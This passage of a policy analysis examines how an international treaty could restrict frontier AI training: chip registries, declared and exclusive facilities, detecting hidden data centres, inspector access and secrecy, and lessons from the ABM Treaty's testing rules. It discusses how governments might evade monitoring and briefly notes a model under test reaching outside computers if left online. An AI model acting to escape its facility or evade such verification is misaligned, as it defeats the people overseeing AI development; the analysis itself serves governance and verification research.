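Governments could lose track of chips. Smugglers leave no formal sales records, and lawful sales are increasing the number of chips in smaller countries. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let foreigners count those in its military data centres. Even if most chips remained in large, known sites, the rest could be enough for a dangerous training run, so the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. Barnett rates losing track of chips as difficult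 to reverse. Secret facilities would be easier to deal with than chips dispersed among many small owners, but only if the government concerned was willing to give them up.

Scher and colleagues observe that if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year, the minimum cluster size that inspectors must monitor falls equally fast. A limit of 16 H100s would then have to drop to a single H100 in two and a half years. At the sixteenfold annual rate that Scher found as a median for catching up with existing models, the drop would take one year. Eventually the limit would reach ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make researchers forget a method.

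Much of the boundary would also become irrelevant once a dangerous model had been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models, at about a terabyte, would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an exempt cluster, and that if the model's parameters became public, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. The cluster limit therefore mainly restricts training, and it depends on nobody having trained such a model before the limit takes effect.

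By contrast, Barnett rates the subversion of monitoring equipment as reversible. If inspectors stopped trusting their instruments, governments could switch off the chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off. Those governments could not use the chips for ordinary inference until someone fixed the problem.

No one knows at what point any of these developments would make recovery impossible, and Barnett concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence that such a point is near. Someone who considers the danger from AI remote could accept this analysis and still decide that tracking chips now costs too much. Barnett replies that the early steps, such as recording where chips are, cost relatively little and do not commit a government to a halt.

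### Why a boundary based on chips may still work

AI chip production is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and that only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow every new chip from these few factories to the site that installs it. Scher and colleagues caution that China has its own emerging supply chain, but they still consider monitoring production feasible.

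The largest data centres are also hard to conceal. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on one open analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. A government hiding a site could make detection harder at any size.

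Engineers might eventually build a boundary into the chips themselves, which could report their location or prove what kind of work they were doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress since the estimate was published in 2024. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree widely, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The draft would also let the treaty's technical body limit the connections between chips in monitored facilities, or the chips' calculation speed, to help inspectors tell permitted inference from prohibited training.

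Chips already in use are a harder problem than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch had identified the sites of about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large facilities and used only public sources.

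## Restricting frontier work to named facilities

A site rule makes chip owners and their governments responsible for reporting where their chips are. A declaration rule requires every large cluster to be in a registered facility, and there may be hundreds of such facilities doing all kinds of permitted work. An exclusive-site rule allows frontier training only at one or a few named sites and bans it everywhere else, even under inspection. Arms control has used both approaches. The START I treaty of 1991 had the United States and the Soviet Union exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 confined certain tests to agreed ranges.

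Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft also requires owners to gather chips in monitored facilities. *A Narrow Path* has no such requirement and instead combines a registry with licences for developers and official approval before training begins.

### Declaring every large cluster

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each government 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction and bring it into a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Nobody may split up a cluster to escape this rule. Within the same 120 days, the government must submit a register of these clusters listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least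 every 90 days.

Governments must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips within a country or abroad. The technical body has to approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency the owner can move the chips first, but the government must report the move as soon as it can. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and salvaging parts requires permission. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

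Inspectors must be able to reach the sites. The draft suggests a possible test, which is whether a team can get from an international airport to any covered cluster within 12 hours. If a country spreads its chips over too many places to monitor, the technical body can order it to consolidate them further. Governments should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, except for equipment that supports the chips, because a mixed site makes it harder to check what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues don't consider this separation essential. Operators commonly mix the two today, and separating them could cost more than the extra monitoring.

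Under one suggested timetable, monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000 and by day 100 at those with more than 100. Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would cover most of them early. Authorities would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities, and governments might buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity. The US government could also take chips by eminent domain if it paid compensation.

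Owners should have reported even the smallest covered clusters by day 100, but Scher and colleagues allow two years to track down clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. A government that was still searching for these clusters could therefore miss the treaty's 120-day deadline in good faith, and one that was hiding clusters could claim that it was still searching.

Other articles govern the use of chips in a declared facility. A training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. If the technical body decides that inspectors can't reliably tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

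### What a site rule adds to a FLOP limit

Suppose inspectors find 1,000 H100-equivalents in an unregistered warehouse. If the treaty contained only a FLOP limit, they would have to show that the chips had performed more than 10²⁴ operations in one training run, and the owner might have deleted the logs. Under a declaration rule, the undeclared cluster would be a violation regardless of what the chips had computed.

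A rule about the building lets inspectors act before an illegal run begins, which matters because large clusters work so quickly. MIRI estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. The draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself after a complaint, and gives the host another 24 hours to open the site once the executive council orders an inspection. If inspectors had to wait for an illegal run to start, they would usually arrive after it had finished.

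Inspectors can also compare a register with other records. If a manufacturer's sales records show that a company bought 5,000 chips and the register lists 3,000, inspectors can ask where the rest went. They still have to check the declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility of undeclared clusters in hidden rooms inside a data centre. It suggests checks to rule these out, and security cameras to show whether anyone has tampered with chips or removed them.

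### How easily others can find a site

How well a declaration rule works depends on the chance of finding what people fail to declare. The table combines estimates from Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which supplies the power figure for the largest size. The times are based on the assumption that the chips work together at half their peak 8-bit speed.

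| H100-equivalents at the site | Estimated power | Estimated time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | Easy, and difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Probably easy unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Uncertain, as it resembles ordinary buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Hard, as it has no distinctive exterior |

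Satellites can spot a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents mainly by its cooling plant, which is large for the building. The facility needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers on such a small building would stand out.

Electricity records become less useful for finding hidden data centres below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, few enough for investigators to visit. The same study puts the number above 0.1 megawatts, the size of a 100-chip site, at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip site. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government running a secret project could deny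 them.

These estimates describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to conceal one, outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its builders would need chips that investigators had lost track of, and there may be enough of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

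The builders would also need power. Scher and colleagues point out that large transmission lines are visible from space, and that burying them is slow work, which satellites would also detect. They suggest inspecting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose heavy electricity use could disguise a data centre. A site with its own generator is harder to detect this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s.

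The people who build, cool and maintain a site may reveal it even if satellites miss it. The MIRI draft would protect workers who report violations and offer them asylum abroad. It also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. But an inspection needs the consent of every member of the executive council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

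Domestic authorities have a much better chance than outsiders of finding small clusters, because they can demand sales records, question technicians and search buildings. A declaration rule should work fairly well against companies and smugglers in a country whose government wants to enforce it. If the government itself is cheating, outsiders can be reasonably confident of finding only very large sites, and they could miss even those.

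### One site for all frontier training

Proposals for a central project differ mainly over who would control it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project, directly controlled by the US government, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. The government could use this power to monopolise what frontier training needs, which would in effect ban such training everywhere else in the country.

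*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The United States would lead the partnership and China would not be part of it, so China would have little reason to give up its own frontier training.

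*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) proposes a joint project for countries it calls "AI bridge powers". It argues that these countries could produce frontier models together and that doing so is essential to their sovereignty. This argument supports building a shared facility, but not closing other facilities.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the most detailed plan of 2026, would put the rules under international control but leave development spread among many organisations rather than centralise training in one place. It recommends "Plan A", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly regulate AI and track 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that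 many companies and countries would be able to catch up to near the frontier.

Even 98.5% coverage would leave untracked about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. If those chips were all as fast as an H100 and someone gathered them in one place, they could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. The danger depends on how many of them a single government or company could bring together.

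Plan A also assumes that the necessary verification technology will take one to two years to develop and untrackable computing will not become feasible for ten years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan takes for granted the political change it depends on. He cites the Plan A authors' own estimates, which give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening and the resulting agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

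A joint facility would be fairly easy to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to show that nobody is misusing them. They think that verifying rules on what other data centres compute would take up to five years of serious preparation. Restricting frontier work to the joint facility would require both kinds of verification, because its members would also have to find and monitor other data centres to know that nobody is doing frontier training there.

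It also gives whoever runs the site control over the most capable models. MIRI's researchers reject a joint project for now because they think no regulator or international body knows how to make superintelligence safe. But among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose, they list a globally monitored development project, after safety researchers have had years of success.

### Remote users, military data centres and attack

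A site rule determines where the chips are, but the people using them can be anywhere. An engineer in one country can work for a company in another and run its training on chips in a third. The MIRI draft makes each government responsible for the part of this work that happens in its jurisdiction. Inspectors at the facility must approve any run above 10²² FLOP, whoever submits it. Customers from countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips, although Scher and colleagues would consider banning this. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also require cloud companies to check who their customers are. None of these measures stops a model under test from reaching outside computers if the facility leaves it connected to the internet.

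Military and intelligence data centres are harder to regulate. Many probably exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft requires governments to declare them like any others. It then allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring, tighter security and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair. These concessions also weaken inspection where a government could most easily hide a project. Exempting military sites altogether would be worse, because a government could then hide a project simply by giving it to the army.

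An enemy could also use a register of data centres as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see some advantage in this, because other countries could more easily disable a government's chips if it broke the agreement, which should deter it from doing so. As a last resort, their draft permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence. But the same sites would be exposed in a war about something else. The draft doesn't require data centres to be far from cities, and many are already near them. Scher and colleagues expect that operators or attackers could shut one down without much damage to its surroundings. An exclusive facility would be even more exposed, since one successful attack could halt all authorised frontier training and one theft could compromise the world's most advanced model.

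### Daley's argument about assurance and secrecy

Inspectors also learn things unrelated to compliance. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's staff get access to all the training code and data before the body allows a training run above 10²² FLOP. They work under supervision, the operator logs what they open, and they may not remove storage devices. These precautions make large-scale copying difficult, but an expert who has read a company's code can still remember its best ideas.

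In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Daley argues that the problem gets harder as monitoring improves. The argument builds on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also shows an adversary where to attack. This trade-off is worst when satellites can't establish compliance and inspectors must enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen together. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are large and visible, but one cluster may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

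Daley then describes a cycle in which governments limit what inspectors can see to protect secrets, which leaves some doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI tools make the checks more effective, but they also extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival collected years earlier. Because the inspected government has to allow for what future tools might reveal, it becomes more reluctant to share anything.

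To escape this circular problem, Daley wants monitoring that is "filterable". It would separate the finding on whether a government is complying from all other information, and that government could check what the other side had collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues propose a similar system, in which data centres would contain special-purpose verification hardware and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, would process the sensitive records without exposing them. They think it could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Daley leaves open whether any such system could withstand a determined state.

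In the meantime, keeping frontier work in dedicated buildings would expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors. This is a practical reason to separate AI chips from other computers, as the MIRI draft favors.

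## How the ABM Treaty separated research from testing

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It is the closest precedent for an agreement that leaves research free but limits testing. The treaty prohibited nationwide defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because each side would have responded to such a defence by building enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States defended silos in North Dakota for less than a year.

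A limit on deployed interceptors would have done little if either side could perfect a nationwide system by calling the work testing and then build it quickly. The negotiators therefore also restricted what each side could develop and test, and where.

### Agreed ranges and prohibited types

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, exempted ABM systems from the deployment limits if a country used them for development or testing within "current or additionally agreed test ranges". Each country could have at most 15 launchers at its ranges, so a range could not become a disguised defence.

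The treaty did not name the ranges, so the negotiators addressed them in side statements, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). The American delegation listed White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and a range near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union. It added that neither side could put ABM equipment at any other range without the other side's agreement. The Soviet delegation replied that both sides already understood which ranges existed and could identify them by their own national means.

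Some tests were illegal even at these ranges, because Article V prohibited the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". A country could quickly spread mobile equipment around its territory, and the other side would have trouble counting it. Weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. The same article banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since these would have weakened the limit of 100 launchers.

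Article VI barred both sides from giving air-defence missiles and other equipment not built for missile defence the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing such equipment "in an ABM mode". The American delegation said it would count a missile as tested in this way if, for example, the missile flew against a target whose path resembled a strategic missile's, or reached an altitude that made no sense for shooting down aircraft. For large electronically steered radars, the two sides agreed that, with certain exceptions, average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could therefore average no more than 30,000 watts.

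The negotiators also had to account for weapons that did not yet work, such as lasers that might destroy a missile in flight. Agreed Statement D covered future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such a system, the two governments would discuss specific limits and amend the treaty. In its letter recommending the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that neither side could deploy such a system until the treaty was amended. A device that assisted an interceptor or radar but could not replace it was an "adjunct" and remained legal.

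### Why the line fell at field testing

The treaty banned "development" of space-based and mobile systems but did not mention research, and it defined neither word. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban applied once a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working version of a device) left the laboratory for field testing. He said an important reason was that laboratory testing would be hard to verify by national technical means, the treaty's term for each side's own satellites, radars and other intelligence tools. Soviet negotiators accepted this meaning implicitly, but the two sides never wrote it down as an agreed definition.

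The ABM Treaty had no inspectors, so each government checked the other's compliance with its own national technical means. Article XII prohibited interference with those means and deliberate concealment. A satellite could photograph a launcher, and a tracking ship could follow an interceptor and its target, but neither could detect a laser on a bench inside a building.

Separating research from testing also suited American plans. The United States had a secret research programme on land-based lasers for missile defence, and Nixon had instructed the negotiators to protect tests of such lasers at fixed sites while banning anything mobile or in space. Both governments could accept unrestricted research because turning a laboratory success into a working defence would still take many years. Large radars alone took years to build, and satellites could see the construction, so each side expected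 ample warning.

### The narrow and broad readings

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a programme to research a shield against nuclear missiles. Some of its designs put lasers in orbit, which Article V seemed to rule out. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed tests of such systems if they used new technologies. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had reached this "broad" reading after two and a half weeks of study.

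The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued from the treaty's text that Article II defined ABM systems as interceptors, launchers and radars of the kinds that existed in 1972. Agreed Statement D treated future systems separately, so, on this reading, the negotiators must have expected somebody to develop them. Sofaer's best argument was that if Article II covered every future technology, Article III already banned its deployment and Statement D added nothing. Lawyers try to avoid readings that make a clause pointless. He also claimed that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit unknown devices.

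Supporters of the "narrow" reading relied on the word "currently" in Article II, which defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. They took the word to mean that the list was a set of examples. Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, had proposed the word in December 1971 after reminding his Soviet counterparts that there could be future systems. They told him that some of their delegation had objected strongly. In an earlier session, another American, Sidney Graybeal, had asked whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components". According to the American record, Viktor Karpov of the Soviet delegation agreed that it did.

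Statement D also has a purpose under the narrow reading, because either side could lawfully build and test a new kind of fixed land-based system, and the two would then need to decide whether either could deploy it. The negotiators had also settled Statement D before they finished Article III.

The Senate had heard the narrow reading when it approved the treaty. In a written reply to a question about lasers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told senators that the treaty prohibited developing or testing space-based systems and left lasers unrestricted only at fixed sites on land. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty partly because it would prevent tests of a laser in space. The State Department's letter described Article II as defining an ABM system "in terms of its function", but the letter's passage on future systems discusses only deployment, which by itself leaves some room for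 the broad reading.

This evidence strongly favours the narrow reading, and of the senior American negotiators only Paul Nitze, by then a Reagan adviser, came to support the broad one. Much of the remaining case for the broad reading was about policy. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which introduces a study by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the narrow reading would turn SDI into an endless research programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that important projects needed long planning, which could begin only once the administration adopted the broad reading. These were reasons to renegotiate the treaty or leave it, and had no bearing on what the two sides had agreed in 1972.

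The table shows what was at stake in practice.

| System | Field testing, narrow reading | Field testing, broad reading | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed land-based interceptors | At agreed ranges | At agreed ranges | In the permitted area, up to 100 |
| Fixed land-based lasers | At agreed ranges | Anywhere | Only after a new agreement |
| Space-based interceptor missiles | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
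| Space-based lasers | Prohibited | Permitted | Only after a new agreement |

The broad reading would have helped SDI less than its supporters hoped. By 1987 the planned first phase of the defence depended on orbiting rockets that would ram Soviet missiles. These rockets were interceptor missiles regardless of how they were guided, so most lawyers who studied the question thought even the broad reading prohibited testing them in space.

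Congress settled the matter through its control of the budget. The administration had promised to follow the narrow reading for the time being, but press leaks in early 1987 suggested that it was about to adopt the broad one. Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin then secured a law that barred spending on tests the narrow reading did not allow, and Congress renewed similar restrictions in the following years. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, requiring presidents to interpret treaties as the Senate and the executive had both understood them at ratification. President George H. W. Bush kept the broad reading as a legal position but did not test under it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

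### Reykjavik and the word "laboratory"

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, a year after the dispute began. The National Security Archive (2006), drawing on secret records from both governments, found that the two leaders almost agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. The deal failed over where the United States could test missile defences.

The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1986) records the last American offer. For ten years, neither side would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and both would comply strictly with it while continuing the "research, development, and testing" that it permitted. Since the two governments disagreed about what it permitted, this wording would have let Washington argue that it could test lasers in orbit. The Soviet text ruled this out by prohibiting tests in space of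 any space-based part of a missile defence and allowing only laboratory research and testing. It was stricter than the narrow reading of the treaty, which allowed experiments in space with devices that could not replace an interceptor or radar.

The two leaders argued about this for hours. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Reagan believed that Congress would not pay for a programme confined to the laboratory, while the Soviet side worried that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Reagan's chief of staff, Donald Regan, told reporters the president had repeatedly refused to halt development and testing because he had promised the American people that he wouldn't. Gorbachev later wrote that he could not agree to eliminate weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space. Klein recounts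 that in their final exchange Gorbachev said he did not know what more he could have done, and Reagan replied that he could have said yes.

The restriction might have hindered SDI less than Reagan feared. Even in 1990, the United States planned no space tests of lasers powerful enough to raise serious treaty questions until the middle of the decade, when most of the ten years would have passed. Some tests of sensors and small interceptors were due sooner. But neither side had defined "laboratory", and a government that suspected the other of wanting to end its programme, or to hide one of its own, had reason to fear the least favourable definition.

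Both leaders held to their positions in the days after the summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sees Gains for Geneva Talks*. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a looser definition of laboratory research, which could include work on the ground at institutes, factories and test ranges.

### Measurable limits on devices in space

Gorbachev also proposed in 1987 that the two sides draw up a list of devices that neither could put into orbit. Soviet negotiators then suggested performance limits for the listed devices. Some American arms-control specialists favoured the same approach, which extended the treaty's existing limit on radars to newer equipment. A device below its limit could go into space for any purpose, and nobody would have to decide whether an experiment counted as research.

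For a laser, the natural quantity to limit is brightness, which measures how much power it can concentrate into a narrow cone. For a perfect beam, brightness B depends on the laser's power P, the area of its mirror A and the wavelength of its light λ:

B = P × A / λ²

American planners wanted to test a space laser called Zenith Star, with a power of about two million watts and a mirror four metres across. At a wavelength of about 2.7 millionths of a metre, the formula gives a brightness of 3.5 × 10¹⁸ watts per steradian, a measure of power within a cone, though the planners expected about 10¹⁸ in practice. Intensity at the target is brightness divided by the square of the distance, so at that brightness the beam would deliver about 11 million watts per square metre at 300 kilometres. Lasers this bright could destroy an unprotected missile hundreds of kilometres away. A limit at, say, a hundredth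 of that brightness would still have allowed communications and scientific work.

In 1988 the Defense Department argued that Zenith Star complied even with the narrow reading. Its lawyers pointed out that the laser turned slowly, that its batteries lasted only half an hour, and that the target rockets would accelerate downwards, while real missiles accelerate upwards. The Soviet Union could not have checked the first two claims from outside. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser the following year, suggested a better test, whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union doing the same thing. The United States never launched Zenith Star.

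Planners also read the term "space-based" narrowly. They argued that Article V did not apply to a device launched from an agreed range that tracked or attacked a target while falling back to Earth, because it never entered orbit. Specialists who wanted clearer rules proposed banning such "pop-up" tests against missiles whose engines were still burning, because only a space-based defence would need to intercept missiles at that stage.

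Performance limits were hard to set because engineers could run a powerful laser just below the permitted brightness and infer how it would perform at full power. Advocates therefore wanted each limit far below what a useful defence required, so that a permitted test would prove little. They also considered a second, lower threshold for each device, above which a government would have to give notice and explain itself before reaching the prohibited level. Other countries could estimate a satellite's performance only roughly, but missile-defence weapons usually differed from ordinary space equipment by much more than the likely error. The Reagan administration declined to negotiate such limits because it did not want to constrain SDI.

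### The 1997 speed limits

The two sides did eventually agree on numerical limits for a different problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed these but restricted defences against "strategic" missiles, a term it did not define. A good enough defence against medium-range missiles might also stop some strategic ones, so American and Russian negotiators began working in 1993 on a dividing line between the two kinds of defence.

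In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two demarcation agreements. The first permitted interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that nobody tested them against target missiles with speeds above 5 kilometres per second or ranges above 3,500 kilometres. These limits roughly coincide, because a ballistic missile must go faster to travel farther. A missile with a range of 500 kilometres reaches about 2 kilometres per second, one with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about 5, and an intercontinental missile reaches about 7.

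The second agreement, on faster interceptors, set the same limits on test targets and banned interceptors in space. The countries could not agree on whether fast interceptors on land, at sea or in the air were otherwise legal, so each government would judge its own.

Target speed was a good choice for a test limit because other countries could measure it with radar and because a country needed to test its interceptors against fast targets. An interceptor that had hit only slower missiles might also hit an intercontinental one, but a government would take a great risk by relying on that. The limit on interceptor speed was easier to criticise, since some legitimate defences against medium-range missiles would need fast interceptors.

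The agreements never took effect. The Russian parliament approved them in May 2000, but President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where Republicans led by Jesse Helms opposed them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, saying that the United States needed defences against attacks by smaller states. The treaty and its restrictions on testing and deployment ended in June 2002.

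### Frontier AI has no visible field test

The ABM Treaty's testing rules depended on weapon designers having to test outdoors. To find out whether an interceptor could hit a warhead, they had to fly it against a target, where the other side could watch. By contrast, an AI developer can train and evaluate a model on the same chips in a data centre. It can even test whether the model breaks into other computers by building a simulated network in the same building, out of sight of satellites.

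Releasing a model to the public is easy to observe and resembles deploying a missile defence. But a restriction that begins at release comes too late for anyone worried about theft of the model or what its developer might do with it in private. Moving from small experiments to a large training run is more like taking a missile defence out of the laboratory, since it needs many more chips. However, training looks the same from outside as running a model, so the MIRI draft relies on inspectors to detect this step.

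The delay between a successful test and use is also much shorter for AI. After testing a prototype interceptor, a government still needed years of visible construction before it could field a system. A developer whose model passes its tests can copy it and use it the same day, if it has the chips. Leaving research unrestricted was therefore less risky under the ABM Treaty than it would be under an AI agreement meant to prevent superintelligence.

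An AI treaty could easily repeat the dispute over "currently consisting of". If it defined training as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a developer could claim the rules did not cover a new technique. Drafters could instead define training by its effect on a model's capabilities and state that any named methods are only examples. They would also have to say whether the limits on experiments, as well as those on finished models, apply to methods that nobody has invented yet.

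## Telling restricted research and testing from permitted work

An AI treaty that limits the size of training runs will probably have to limit research too, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, which could leave inspectors with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might even find a way to build superintelligence without deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models. Limits on chips would do little to prevent this if the new method needed few of them.

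Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and say they want theirs to be as narrow as possible. But MIRI has published two versions of the relevant article, one much narrower than the other.

### Two versions of the research article

The version of *Article VIII* on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, restricts all research in five categories. The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and it qualifies some of the categories.

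| Subject | Website version restricts | Paper version restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
| Training across many sites | All distributed methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the compute thresholds |
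| AI outside machine learning | All research | Research that meets the general test above |
| Chips | Better designs and manufacturing | Better designs and manufacturing |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Nothing, unless the work advances general cognitive capabilities |

Suppose eleven teams each find a change that cuts training computation by 10%. If the reductions compound, training a model takes 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of the original computation. That is more than a threefold improvement, about what Scher and colleagues expect from a typical year of research. The website version restricts the work of all eleven teams. Under the paper's version, each team could reasonably say that a 10% reduction is not dramatic. That wording would cover an advance like the Transformer but could miss the accumulation of small gains, which is one of the paper's own reasons for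 restricting research.

The broader view appears in the paper's commentary, under which the ban "would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Two governments could therefore cite the same document for different readings, one relying on the article and the other on the commentary, much as the two sides in the ABM dispute cited different parts of the negotiating record.

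Both versions divide restricted research into two classes. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available for review by the Research Controls division of the treaty's technical body. They must prevent prohibited research (called "banned" in the website version), and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Neither version assigns the categories of restricted research to these classes. The division would do that later, and could also redraw the boundaries, under the treaty's amendment procedure. Drafters need some flexibility because methods change, but governments would sign without knowing how much research they had agreed to ban.

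Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government decides otherwise. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this rule violates the right to free speech.

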